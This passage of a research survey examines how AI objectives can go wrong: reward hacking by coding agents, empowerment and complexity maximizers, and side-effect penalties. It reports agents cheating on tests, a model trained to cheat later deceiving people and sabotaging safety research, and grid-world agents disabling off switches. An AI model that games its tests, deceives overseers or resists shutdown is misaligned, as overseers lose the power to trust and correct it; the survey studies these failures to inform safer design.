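### Whether language models understand unstated limits

Most of the systems in the early examples had no representation of what their designers wanted. GenProg, for instance, had no way to represent the fact that a sorting program should return the numbers it received. Language models do represent such facts, which may be the best reason to doubt that the early examples apply to them.

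An example from Russell shows the dispute most clearly. He imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumor, because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad replies that this would be likely only if designers had to code the goal as a bare formula. Following the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, he argues that language models have a consistently good understanding of morality and so are much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. His evidence is that GPT-4o refused the tumor plan even after he made a fast cure its only aim.

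Understanding what users want is not enough to stop coding agents from cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models that cheated on its tasks showed awareness that users would not want this, and "disavow cheating strategies when asked". Rogero reproduces METR's results for several wordings of one request. The cheating rate was 80% with the original wording, 95% when the request said to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, 80% when it said not to cheat, and 70% both when it said not to "reward hack" and when it appealed to the needs of Alzheimer's research. Some of these differences may be noise, but none of the wordings came close to stopping the cheating.

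Agents also cheat in a different situation from the one Thorstad tested. A coding agent finds its shortcut halfway through a task, often after honest attempts have failed, and nobody asks it whether the shortcut is acceptable. An experiment by Anthropic suggests that good behavior in conversation may not carry over to such work. According to Rogero, a model that learned to cheat during training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

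There is also evidence for Thorstad's view. Clear instructions and the option to ask for a human each sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating on some tasks. Neither would have affected a formula-driven optimizer like GenProg. The models have evidently learned something about what people want, and this affects their behavior when the instructions emphasize it.

The harms also differ greatly in size. Many people who would copy a homework answer would never hurt anyone, and a model might likewise give little weight to a test but great weight to human life. Thorstad asks those who predict catastrophe for reasons to expect agents that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that value something else enough to outweigh it. Cheating on a coding test doesn't establish either. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss because it had victims who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic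 has also reported high-stakes simulations in which models acting as agents helped users commit fraud and coached people to disclose confidential information, though it stresses that these were not real incidents. All of these harms are still much less severe than giving people tumors.

A better test would give an agent a measurable goal and make it give up some of its score to spare a living thing. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) is a test along these lines, in which language models direct two tractors through a simulated cornfield with animals in it. The visible task is to harvest the corn, but the test measures whether the models avoid the animals and how much they will give up to do so. The amount matters because an agent that cares only slightly about animals will steer around them when the detour is short and drive over them when it is long.

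## Objectives that reward complexity or open options

An agent that maximizes entropy or captured energy gains nothing by leaving a forest standing, because neither objective rewards structure. A designer could try to reward structure directly, or reward the number of futures that remain possible, since living things seem to keep many futures open. Either way, we have to ask what the maximum would look like and whether it would include today's organisms.

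### Apparent complexity, sophistication and logical depth

Apparent complexity, the description length of a state after smoothing, is low for both a uniform picture and fine random noise. But an agent can raise it by making the noise coarser. Suppose a picture has 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and smoothing averages each block of 10 by 10 cells and sorts the average into one of three shades. The highest-scoring pictures are mosaics of 10,000 blocks with randomly chosen shades, which take about 15,850 bits to describe. No picture of a landscape could score higher, although these mosaics are as meaningless as television static.

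Sophistication has no fixed smoothing rule for an agent to exploit, but it stays low for the output of any short random process. Aaronson and colleagues prove this by considering the set of outputs that the process produces with about the same probability as the actual one. A description of the process and that probability specifies the set, and the actual output is almost certainly a typical member. For a coffee cup with a million cells, that description is as long as the simulation program plus perhaps a few dozen bits, whether the cream is in tendrils or fully mixed.

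Some strings of n bits have a sophistication of nearly n, so almost nothing in them is incidental. But the only known way to produce one is a diagonal argument, which constructs a string to escape every simpler description. The best program for such a string also needs a running time that grows faster than any computable function of its sophistication (Finzi et al.). An agent could never confirm that it had reached the maximum. Forests and people probably have low sophistication, so keeping them would not help the agent maximize it.

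Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth*, which is roughly the time that the shortest program for producing an object takes to run. The usual definition uses the fastest program whose length is within a few bits of the shortest, so that the result doesn't depend on a single program's running time. A uniform object is shallow because a simple loop prints it quickly. A random object is also shallow because its program contains the whole object and only copies it out. A deep object has a short program that takes a long time to run.

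Aaronson and colleagues object that short, fast programs can also produce very complicated patterns, as the Game of Life does, so running time is a doubtful stand-in for complexity. Maximizing depth poses a bigger problem for a designer. Suppose an agent fills a million-bit memory with zeros, scrambles them for a thousand years using a rule that has no shortcut, and stores the result. The memory is extremely deep because the short program that produces it takes a thousand years to run, but its contents would seem random to anyone who looked at them.

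A genome might also count as deep, because billions of years of evolution produced it, so an agent might keep one for a while. But two copies of a deep object are hardly deeper than one. The agent could preserve nearly all of the depth by storing a single copy of each genome, and use the organisms as material for a computer that scrambled bits for longer.

### Light-cone complexity and integrated information

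*Light-cone complexity*, proposed by Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, measures how much a system's past reveals about its future. A point's past light cone contains everything that could have influenced it, and its future light cone contains everything it could influence. If H stands for entropy in bits, the complexity at that point is

H(past) + H(future) − H(past and future together).

This is the mutual information between the two cones. It is low for a uniform system because there is nothing to predict, and low for noise because the past does not help predict the future.

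In a row of cells where influence spreads by one cell per step, the past and future of each cell, taken ten steps each way, cover the same 21 cells. The complexity is zero if every cell always holds a 0, and also if every cell gets a new random bit at each step. But if every cell gets a random bit at the start and keeps it forever, the past determines all 21 bits of the future.

Aaronson and colleagues describe the same failure in a cup of coffee that changes very slowly. If only one particle of cream moves at each step, the complexity stays large even after the liquids have fully mixed, because the cup's random arrangement a moment from now will be almost the same as it was a moment ago. They think the definition could probably be repaired. An agent maximizing complexity as currently defined would try to carry as much information as possible from past to future, so it would turn its matter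 into dense, durable memory, which it could fill with the results of coin tosses. Living things also carry information forward, but they use most of their matter for other purposes.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed *integrated information* as a measure of consciousness. It is the information a whole system's state gives about the state before or after it, beyond what the system's parts give separately. The parts come from whichever division of the system loses the least information.

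An early version of the measure is easy to calculate for two cells that each hold one bit. If the cells swap bits at every step, the pair's present state completely determines its next state, which provides 2 bits of information. Neither cell's present bit gives any information about its own next bit, so the parts contribute nothing and the integrated information is 2 bits. If each cell keeps its own bit, the parts provide as much information as the whole, and the integrated information is zero. It is also zero if both bits change at random.

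In a 2014 blog post, Scott Aaronson argued that a large, regular network of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain without doing anything intelligent. Tononi replied that such a grid would be conscious. An agent maximizing integrated information might build enormous grids that, if Aaronson is right, experience nothing. Even if Tononi is right and the grids have experiences, the measure doesn't distinguish good experiences from bad ones. The agent would have no reason to make anyone well off, and it could take apart existing brains whenever their matter would produce more integrated information in a grid.

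### Measures that depend on the observer or on energy

Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity is the most developed recent attempt to measure the structure that an observer with limited computing power can find in data. They estimate it by training a neural network on the data and measuring how far and how quickly its prediction error falls.

Random and pseudorandom data have close to zero epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit for other data, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, they guarantee only logarithmic growth, so going from a million bits of data to a trillion only doubles the guaranteed amount. The proof uses a counting argument and doesn't produce an example, so it doesn't show what data with the greatest epiplexity would look like.

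Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for choosing training data, and they stress that it does not show whether the structure it measures is useful for any particular task. It would have other drawbacks as an agent's objective. An observer with little computing power learns to recognize the small moving patterns in the Game of Life, while one with unlimited power can just run the rules. Such structure can therefore stop counting toward the score as the agent's computers improve. Epiplexity is also a property of data, so detailed recordings of a rainforest could score as high as a living one.

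Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, account for energy by defining thermodynamic efficiency as the gain in a system's predictability divided by the work needed to adjust the system, for instance by changing its temperature. For the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets, they show that this ratio grows without limit as the grid approaches its critical temperature, where patches of every size form. A short objective can thus have an optimum with structure at every scale, between order and disorder.

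Even so, the structured thing need not be alive, and an agent could satisfy the objective with magnets alone. Criticality can also harm living things. Chen and Prokopenko describe a simulated forest in which trees sprout at random, lightning occasionally strikes, and fire spreads from each burning tree to its neighbors. When lightning is rare enough, the forest settles near its critical state, where fires come in all sizes and some burn a cluster of trees that spans the forest.

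### Causal entropic forces

Tegmark's list of candidate goals included "causal entropy". Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, introduced it as part of a proposed link between intelligence and entropy. In place of the number of arrangements a system could be in now, they considered the paths it could follow over the next τ seconds. The causal path entropy of a starting state x₀ is

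S(x₀, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | x₀) ln Pr(path | x₀),

where the integral covers all possible paths of that duration and k is Boltzmann's constant. If only two paths are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is k ln 2. With eight equally likely paths, it is k ln 8, or three times as much.

They then imagined a force that pushes the system toward states with more varied futures:

F = T ∇S.

The gradient ∇S points in the direction in which S rises fastest, and T is a "causal path temperature" that sets the strength of the force. The force vanishes if τ is zero, if the system behaves the same way everywhere, or if nothing about its future is random.

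Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force on several simple systems. A particle in a box moved to the middle. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it upright, although they applied the force only to the cart. They explain that an upright pole can easily fall to any other angle, so it has more possible futures than a hanging one. The cart balanced the pole only when the force was strong enough to lift the pole and τ was longer than the pole's natural swing.

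Two other simulations resembled tests of animal intelligence. In one, a disc too wide to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which freed a third disc stuck inside. In the other, two discs in separate compartments pulled opposite ends of a string at the same time to bring an object within reach.

Ball (2013) pointed out that nothing in physics makes these particles obey a causal entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer imposed the force, though they suggest that evolution might favor organisms that behave as if it acted on them. A designer could impose the same rule on a machine, so Ball's point does not count against using it as an objective.

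A more serious criticism, from Kappen (2018) in *Comment*, is that the force should be zero in all of their examples. If time advances in small steps and each step depends only on the current state, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. The random part of each step follows a bell curve, whose entropy depends only on its width. If the width is the same everywhere, every starting point has the same path entropy, so the entropy does not rise in any direction. For example, a walker who tosses a coin every second to choose between left and right accumulates one bit of path entropy per second from any starting point.

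Kappen considers ways the formula might still explain the results. Walls that absorbed the particle would make the starting point matter, but Wissner-Gross and Freer say that their particles bounce off. In continuous time, the path entropy is infinite, and making it finite requires a comparison process that they do not specify. If part of the system is hidden, the steps no longer depend only on the visible state, which might explain the tool and string puzzles but not the particle or the pole. The simulations may well have behaved as reported, but Kappen's argument means that the stated formula does not explain their behavior.

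Where the noise does vary, the same calculation implies that a maximizer would head for the noisiest place it could find, because doubling the width of the random part adds one bit to every step. If it could change its surroundings, it could raise its score by making them hotter and more turbulent. Causal path entropy rewards varied futures, even if the agent cannot control which one happens.

### Empowerment

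*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, counts only the variety that an agent controls. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations:

Empowerment = max over P(A) of I(A; O).

A is a sequence of actions, O is what the agent observes afterward, and I is their mutual information. The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. Mutual information equals the entropy of the observations minus the entropy that remains once the actions are known, so the measure rewards varied observations and penalizes observations that are unpredictable given the actions.

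The table shows how this works for four buttons and four lamps, when a person presses each button equally often.

| What the buttons do | Variety of outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Each lights its own lamp | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| All light the same lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Each press lights a random lamp | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Each lights its own lamp, but half the time a visitor switches to a random one | 2 bits | 0.45 bits |

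Empowerment gives no credit for noise, which is a clear improvement on path entropy. But an agent that maximized its own empowerment could be dangerous, because people do things it can't predict, and this can lower its empowerment. In the last row, the agent would increase its empowerment from 0.45 bits to 2 by locking out the visitor.

The agent also benefits from having more states to choose among, because its empowerment over an object is at most the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can put the object in. For a fixed amount of energy, this number is largest when entropy is highest, which is why Lloyd's one-kilogram computer had the most memory as a plasma. With perfect control, an agent could get up to 2 × 10³¹ bits of empowerment from a kilogram of plasma, and no more than that from a kilogram of living matter. The maximum of empowerment would then look as uniform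 as the maximum of entropy.

The number of action sequences available to an agent also limits its empowerment. If it presses one of four buttons at each of ten steps, it has 4¹⁰ possible sequences and at most 20 bits of empowerment. Once every sequence reliably leads to a different result, taking over more of the world can't increase the agent's empowerment. Empowerment over a short period with fixed controls is therefore a much less destructive objective than captured energy. An agent could raise the limit by adding buttons or planning further ahead.

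Kiefer also discusses the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep both its actions and the resulting states as varied as possible for as long as it can. Such an agent avoids death even without an explicit survival instinct, because it can't vary anything once it is dead. It would avoid an off switch for the same reason. Gizmodo's 2013 interview with Wissner-Gross, *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, presents the drive to preserve one's future freedom of action both as a way to build AI and as an explanation of how a world-dominating AI might arise.

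### When a means becomes the goal

People usually value open options as a means to something else, and an agent that values them for their own sake may never use them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go, using an agent that moves between three states. The common state has a reward of 0. The instrumental goal is unpleasant in itself and has a reward of −1. The real goal has a large reward, M, and sends the agent back to the common state. At each step in the common state, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε.

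If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, a full round trip takes 102 steps on average. The agent earns 100 at the real goal and loses 1 on the way, for an average of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. By this faulty measure, making the round trip averages about 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The best policy under the faulty measure is therefore to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average possible.

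With these numbers, any reward above about 0.99 has the same effect as a reward of 5, and 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for the real goal. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, in this environment, however slightly the faulty reward mixes a state's own worth with its usefulness for the future, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Marklund and colleagues think other environments are vulnerable when they have both highly rewarding states that the agent can't visit often and useful but unrewarding states where it can linger. Their theorem covers only the three-state example. But the mistake of rewarding a state for what it leads to is easy to make, because people's choices reflect what they expect to happen later. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to stay healthy. A common method for learning rewards from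 choices ignores this. Marklund and colleagues show that, when people compare single steps from the same starting point, the method can learn the value of a state's prospects as if it were the state's own reward.

An objective that rewards open options can discourage choosing any of them. A person with three job offers has more options before accepting one than after. An agent that maximized that person's options at every moment might keep all three offers open for as long as possible.

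### Assistants that expand other people's options

Some researchers have used empowerment to build assistants that increase a person's options instead of the assistant's own. This is attractive because the assistant doesn't have to work out what the person wants. Myers, Ellis and colleagues trained agents this way in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). They acknowledge that the main risk is a conflict with the person's actual goal, since pursuing one goal can limit a person's ability to pursue others. They also note that flipping one sign in the objective would make the agent minimize the person's empowerment.

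*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing and coding. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a probability above a threshold, and then stop. If each successive word had a probability of 0.9 and the threshold were 0.5, the assistant would write six words, because the probability of all seven would be only 0.48. The assistant fills in the predictable parts, and the person keeps control of the design decisions. Here the objective seems harmless and useful, mainly because the assistant can affect only the next few lines of text.

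When other people share the space, it matters whose options the assistant expands. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. An assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less influence over future states than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts where this happened, out of 100 random layouts per row.

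| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighboring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighboring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had a reason to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stopped on the goal itself. Another never moved the box that trapped the bystander in a corner, because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. In both cases, the bystander lost influence because the assistant's objective didn't include the bystander.

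The two assistants differ greatly in the last row. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to stop interference with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximizing assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options, which reduced the incentive to freeze anyone. Its restraint therefore came from that assumption, not from any concern for the bystander.

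Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective increased that empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned less reward, and Yang and colleagues see no obvious way to decide how much weight each person should get.

### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham proposed the most ambitious objective of this kind. It is meant to cover everyone at once and is based on how many goals people could achieve, whatever their actual goals are. Their follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives much of the formula from axioms.

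A goal, in this framework, is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. Let C be the probability that the person would achieve a particular goal by trying, reduced somewhat if it would take a long time. The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C²,

where the sum covers all possible goals. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible results, has four goals with a probability of 1/2 each. That gives log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability, so an agent can't score by adding noise.

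The power of a whole population is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum covers all people and ξ sets how strongly the formula favors those with the least power. The objective then combines P over time and across uncertain futures, again with a penalty for inequality.

Suppose two people have one bit each and ξ is 1. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the agent takes away one person's only bit, that person's term rises to 1 and the total exceeds 1 however much power the other person gains, so no benefit to one person can make up for taking the other's last choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that this protection extends to trade-offs against k other people, each starting with one bit, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

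With ξ = 1, the first paper's setting, a person's last choice is protected against gains for only one other person. If three people have one bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking one person's bit and raising the other two to three bits each reduces the sum to 1.25, so the agent would do it. To protect a person's last choice against gains for a million others, ξ would have to be about 20, and for eight billion others, about 33. At those values, the objective would depend almost entirely on the power of whoever had the least.

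In the first paper, Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a person from the rest of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it never learned where the person wanted to go. The other behavior they describe comes from mathematical analysis or conjecture:

- The robot offers a limited menu, because people make more mistakes when they have too many options.
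- It asks for confirmation. In one example, where a person makes mistakes 10% of the time, it waits for an order and one confirmation before acting.
- It usually lets people pause it, unless they rely on it too heavily or would pause it too often.
- It usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help.
- It may give people false beliefs about one another if that would help them achieve more.

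Heitzig and Potham are not sure that the last two are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. This reasoning holds only if the formula is right. A robot that overestimated its own usefulness would resist being switched off, and people would find it hard to correct the overestimate. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach, including its model of human behavior.

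This objective comes closer than the others to protecting what exists. The possible goals cover every state of the world, so some of them require a living forest, and destroying the forest would make those goals unachievable. But new goals can outweigh that loss. If half of a person's achievable goals required the forest, that person would lose one bit if it were destroyed. An agent that could more than double the person's remaining goals by clearing the land would score higher by clearing it. Animals count only through what people might want to do with them or for them.

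The objective also depends on who counts as a person. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with this question and with population ethics, the study of how to value different numbers of people. Each person adds a positive term to the sum in the formula, and a larger sum means a lower score. If the list of people is fixed, the agent has a strong reason to keep everyone on it alive and capable, since a person with no influence adds a large term. But if newborns are added to the list, each birth lowers the score, so the agent has a reason to discourage births.

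### A physical theory of intelligence

A designer might still hope that physics itself gives an intelligent system a reason to preserve structure. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) starts from a generalization of Landauer's principle, under which every irreversible step of information processing uses physical resources. It defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work a system does per unit of information it processes irreversibly. It also defines consciousness, in a strictly operational sense, as the amount of goal-directed work the system does per unit of information it preserves.

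Fagan argues that processes that preserve structure can reduce the irreversible processing needed for sustained work. A system that keeps a good map, for example, doesn't have to erase and redraw it every day. He outlines an approach to AI safety that limits irreversible information flow and entropy production and keeps structure stable. By this argument, a long-lived agent has good reason to maintain its memory, its machinery and whatever supplies them with energy.

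It gives the agent much less reason to maintain anything else. Fagan measures an agent's causal effect on the world as

W = W_port − ΔA,

where W_port is the energy the agent sends out and ΔA is the resulting change in the environment's stored capacity for work, compared with what would have happened if the agent had been passive. When the environment loses capacity, ΔA is negative and W increases. Suppose an agent uses a match that releases about 1,000 joules to burn the living matter on one square meter of land, which holds about 10⁸ joules. Its effect is then about 100,000 times the energy it put in, and deciding to strike the match takes very little information.

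Fagan counts only the part of W that serves the agent's goal, so a fire would count as intelligent only if it served that goal. This means the theory measures how efficiently an agent pursues a goal but doesn't specify what the goal should be. An agent whose goal was to release heat could burn every forest it didn't need and still be highly intelligent by this definition.

People might be safe if they were part of the system whose structure the agent had to maintain. But Fagan identifies the physically meaningful agent with the smallest boundary that maximizes the two efficiencies, so people would fall inside it only as long as including them made the system more efficient.

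## Objectives that protect what exists or limit optimization

A designer who cannot define structure can instead write an objective that refers to the existing world, which already contains it. "Move as few particles as possible" is a simple example, but an agent that followed it would never do anything useful. Researchers have therefore combined ordinary objectives with penalties for *side effects*, which are changes that the task doesn't require. Others have proposed asking the agent for a fixed amount of something instead of as much as possible, or limiting how hard it searches for the best plan.

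### Penalties for changing the world

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a reward at each step of

r − β × d(s, s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the present state, and s′ is a *baseline*, the state it is compared with. The function d measures how much the two states differ, and β sets the weight of that difference. With a suitable β, a robot will walk around a vase, because the detour loses it little reward, but it will still break eggs if its task is to make an omelette.

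A simple choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But a single irreversible act brings the penalty to its maximum, so further damage doesn't increase it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a longer route and push it sideways. Neither push is exactly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The penalty was therefore the same for both, and the agent pushed the box into the corner.

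*Relative reachability* measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s, s′) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

R(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, and it shrinks as the number of steps needed to reach x grows. In an undiscounted version, R(s, x) is 1 for every state the agent can be sure of reaching eventually. With this penalty, the agent took the longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

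The measure is less sensitive to the amount of damage than it looks. Suppose a room has ten vases, and the agent can break them but not repair them. The vases have 1,024 possible combinations of intact and broken, all reachable at the start. In the undiscounted version, breaking one vase rules out half the combinations, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking all ten leaves one combination, so the penalty is just under 1. If an agent has to break one vase, breaking the other nine as well therefore adds less to the penalty than breaking the first did.

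The penalty also depends on what counts as a state. In the grid worlds, a state is the position of a few objects, so losing one object adds substantially to the penalty. If the states were exact arrangements of atoms, so few of them would contain a living forest that burning it would add almost nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but the designer would again have to supply information about what is worth keeping.

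Computing the penalty exactly is impractical outside toy worlds. It requires a simulator to work out the baseline, as well as the distance between every pair of states, which means a trillion distances for a world with a million states.

### What to compare the world with

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tried it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a certain square, but it took the dish off the belt first, because the customer eating it would have counted as an irreversible change. On a larger scale, this baseline would reward an agent for keeping the world as it was, including by stopping people from eating, building and growing old.

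Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted solves that problem, but it can lead the agent to undo its own useful work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end, where it would fall and break. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because an intact vase differed from the world without the agent, in which the vase would have broken. A medical agent with this baseline might save a patient and then have a reason to let the patient die.

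The third option is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The table shows how agents behaved with the discounted form of relative reachability.

| Baseline | Food on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | Takes the food away | Rescues the vase |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Leaves the food alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
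| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Leaves the food alone | Rescues the vase |

The last baseline does best here, but it still misses some damage. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment would crash the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. The baseline can also miss delayed damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens a door to go to a shop. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterward. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it.

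Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt both undo something the agent did, but only closing the door is desirable. The 2020 paper recommends combining the never-acted baseline with a task reward given for every moment the vase is intact, rather than once for rescuing it. This works if the designer can say which of the agent's effects should last.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

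*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the full set of states with a list of other goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defines the agent's reward for taking action a in state s as

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the task reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still get from auxiliary goal i after the action. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action would change their values to 10, 6 and 12. The sizes of the changes add up to 6, and dividing by the original total of 30 gives 0.2. If λ is 0.67, the agent will take the action only for a task reward above about 0.13.

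The formula penalizes gains as well as losses, which is important for keeping the agent correctable. An agent that is about to be switched off can improve its chances of achieving nearly any goal by disabling the switch. In the 2018 experiments, agents that compared the world with one where they never acted disabled an off switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted gains too. However, penalizing gains also gives the agent less reason to make improvements.

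Turner used randomly generated auxiliary goals to test variants of the method in five grid worlds. To pass, the agent had to avoid a different behavior in each world: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
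| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compares with the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Compares with never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Counts only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The full method needed an accurate simulator of the environment. A version that learned without one failed the off-switch test, because disabling the switch a moment early barely changes the agent's prospects compared with waiting one step. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough, which suggests that an action that hinders one goal usually hinders many others.

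Turner then used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life with billions of possible states. The agents earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns, while a separate, hidden score measured how much they disturbed green patterns. This time the penalty used only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

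| Task | Disturbance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | About the same |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty counted the cells that had changed since the start. In two of the tasks where only the agent moved, an agent with this penalty disturbed even less than one using Turner's method, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned nothing. Turner's method was also sensitive to its settings, and an agent with too high a λ stopped moving.

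A penalty weight λ that restrains a weak agent may not restrain a strong one. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and eliminated every auxiliary prospect, so the penalty was λ. The reward for the goal was 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. An agent that could earn 1,000 by eliminating every auxiliary prospect would do so unless λ was at least 1,000. If the reward is captured energy, it has no low upper limit, and a more capable agent can find larger rewards. Turner says the thesis does not offer an approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

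In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) add that the original method needs the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Their version replaces the auxiliary values with scores from five small language models and raises λ after each violation. They tested it on text-based adventure games with ethical choices, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the decisions. The table gives the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

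| Target rate of violations | Actual rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest choice | 0% | 35.0 |

The first reductions did not lower the agent's performance, but stricter targets removed most of its advantage over always playing safe. Adjusting λ after violations makes sense for lies and thefts in a game, but it would come too late if the violation were the destruction of a biosphere.

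### Credit for future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 proposal rewards the agent for leaving the world in a state where the agent could still do other tasks. If the current task ended now and the agent received a random new goal, reaching it would take N steps. The extra reward is the average of γᴺ over all possible goals, multiplied by β and by the chance that the task has just ended. With γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away contributes 0.90, one a hundred steps away contributes 0.37, and an unreachable one contributes nothing.

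In this form, the proposal can give the agent a reason to interfere, as can every objective that rewards open options. The agent took the customer's sushi because many possible tasks involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start, and replace N with the larger of the two agents' step counts. The real agent then gets no credit for making a goal easier to reach than it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Doing nothing earns the highest possible credit, so the extra reward never gives the agent a reason to interfere.

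The table gives the number of undesirable acts per episode. "Coins" is a puzzle with two coins and two boxes that can get stuck.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with the idle agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three coins and three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to approximate it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

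The proof that the agent won't interfere also requires a world without chance. Suppose a visitor walks into the room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should let the visitor break the vase if that would have happened anyway, and keep the vase intact otherwise. To do both, it has to compare the world with what this particular visitor would have done, not with an average over possible visitors. Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to make this comparison outside a simulation.

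All these penalties use existing structure without having to define it, an advantage over the complexity measures. But they need a good model of what would happen without the agent, and a description of the world that gives a forest more weight than a rearrangement of gas. Nobody has shown that they work for an agent that can reshape its surroundings on a large scale.

### Aiming for a level instead of a maximum

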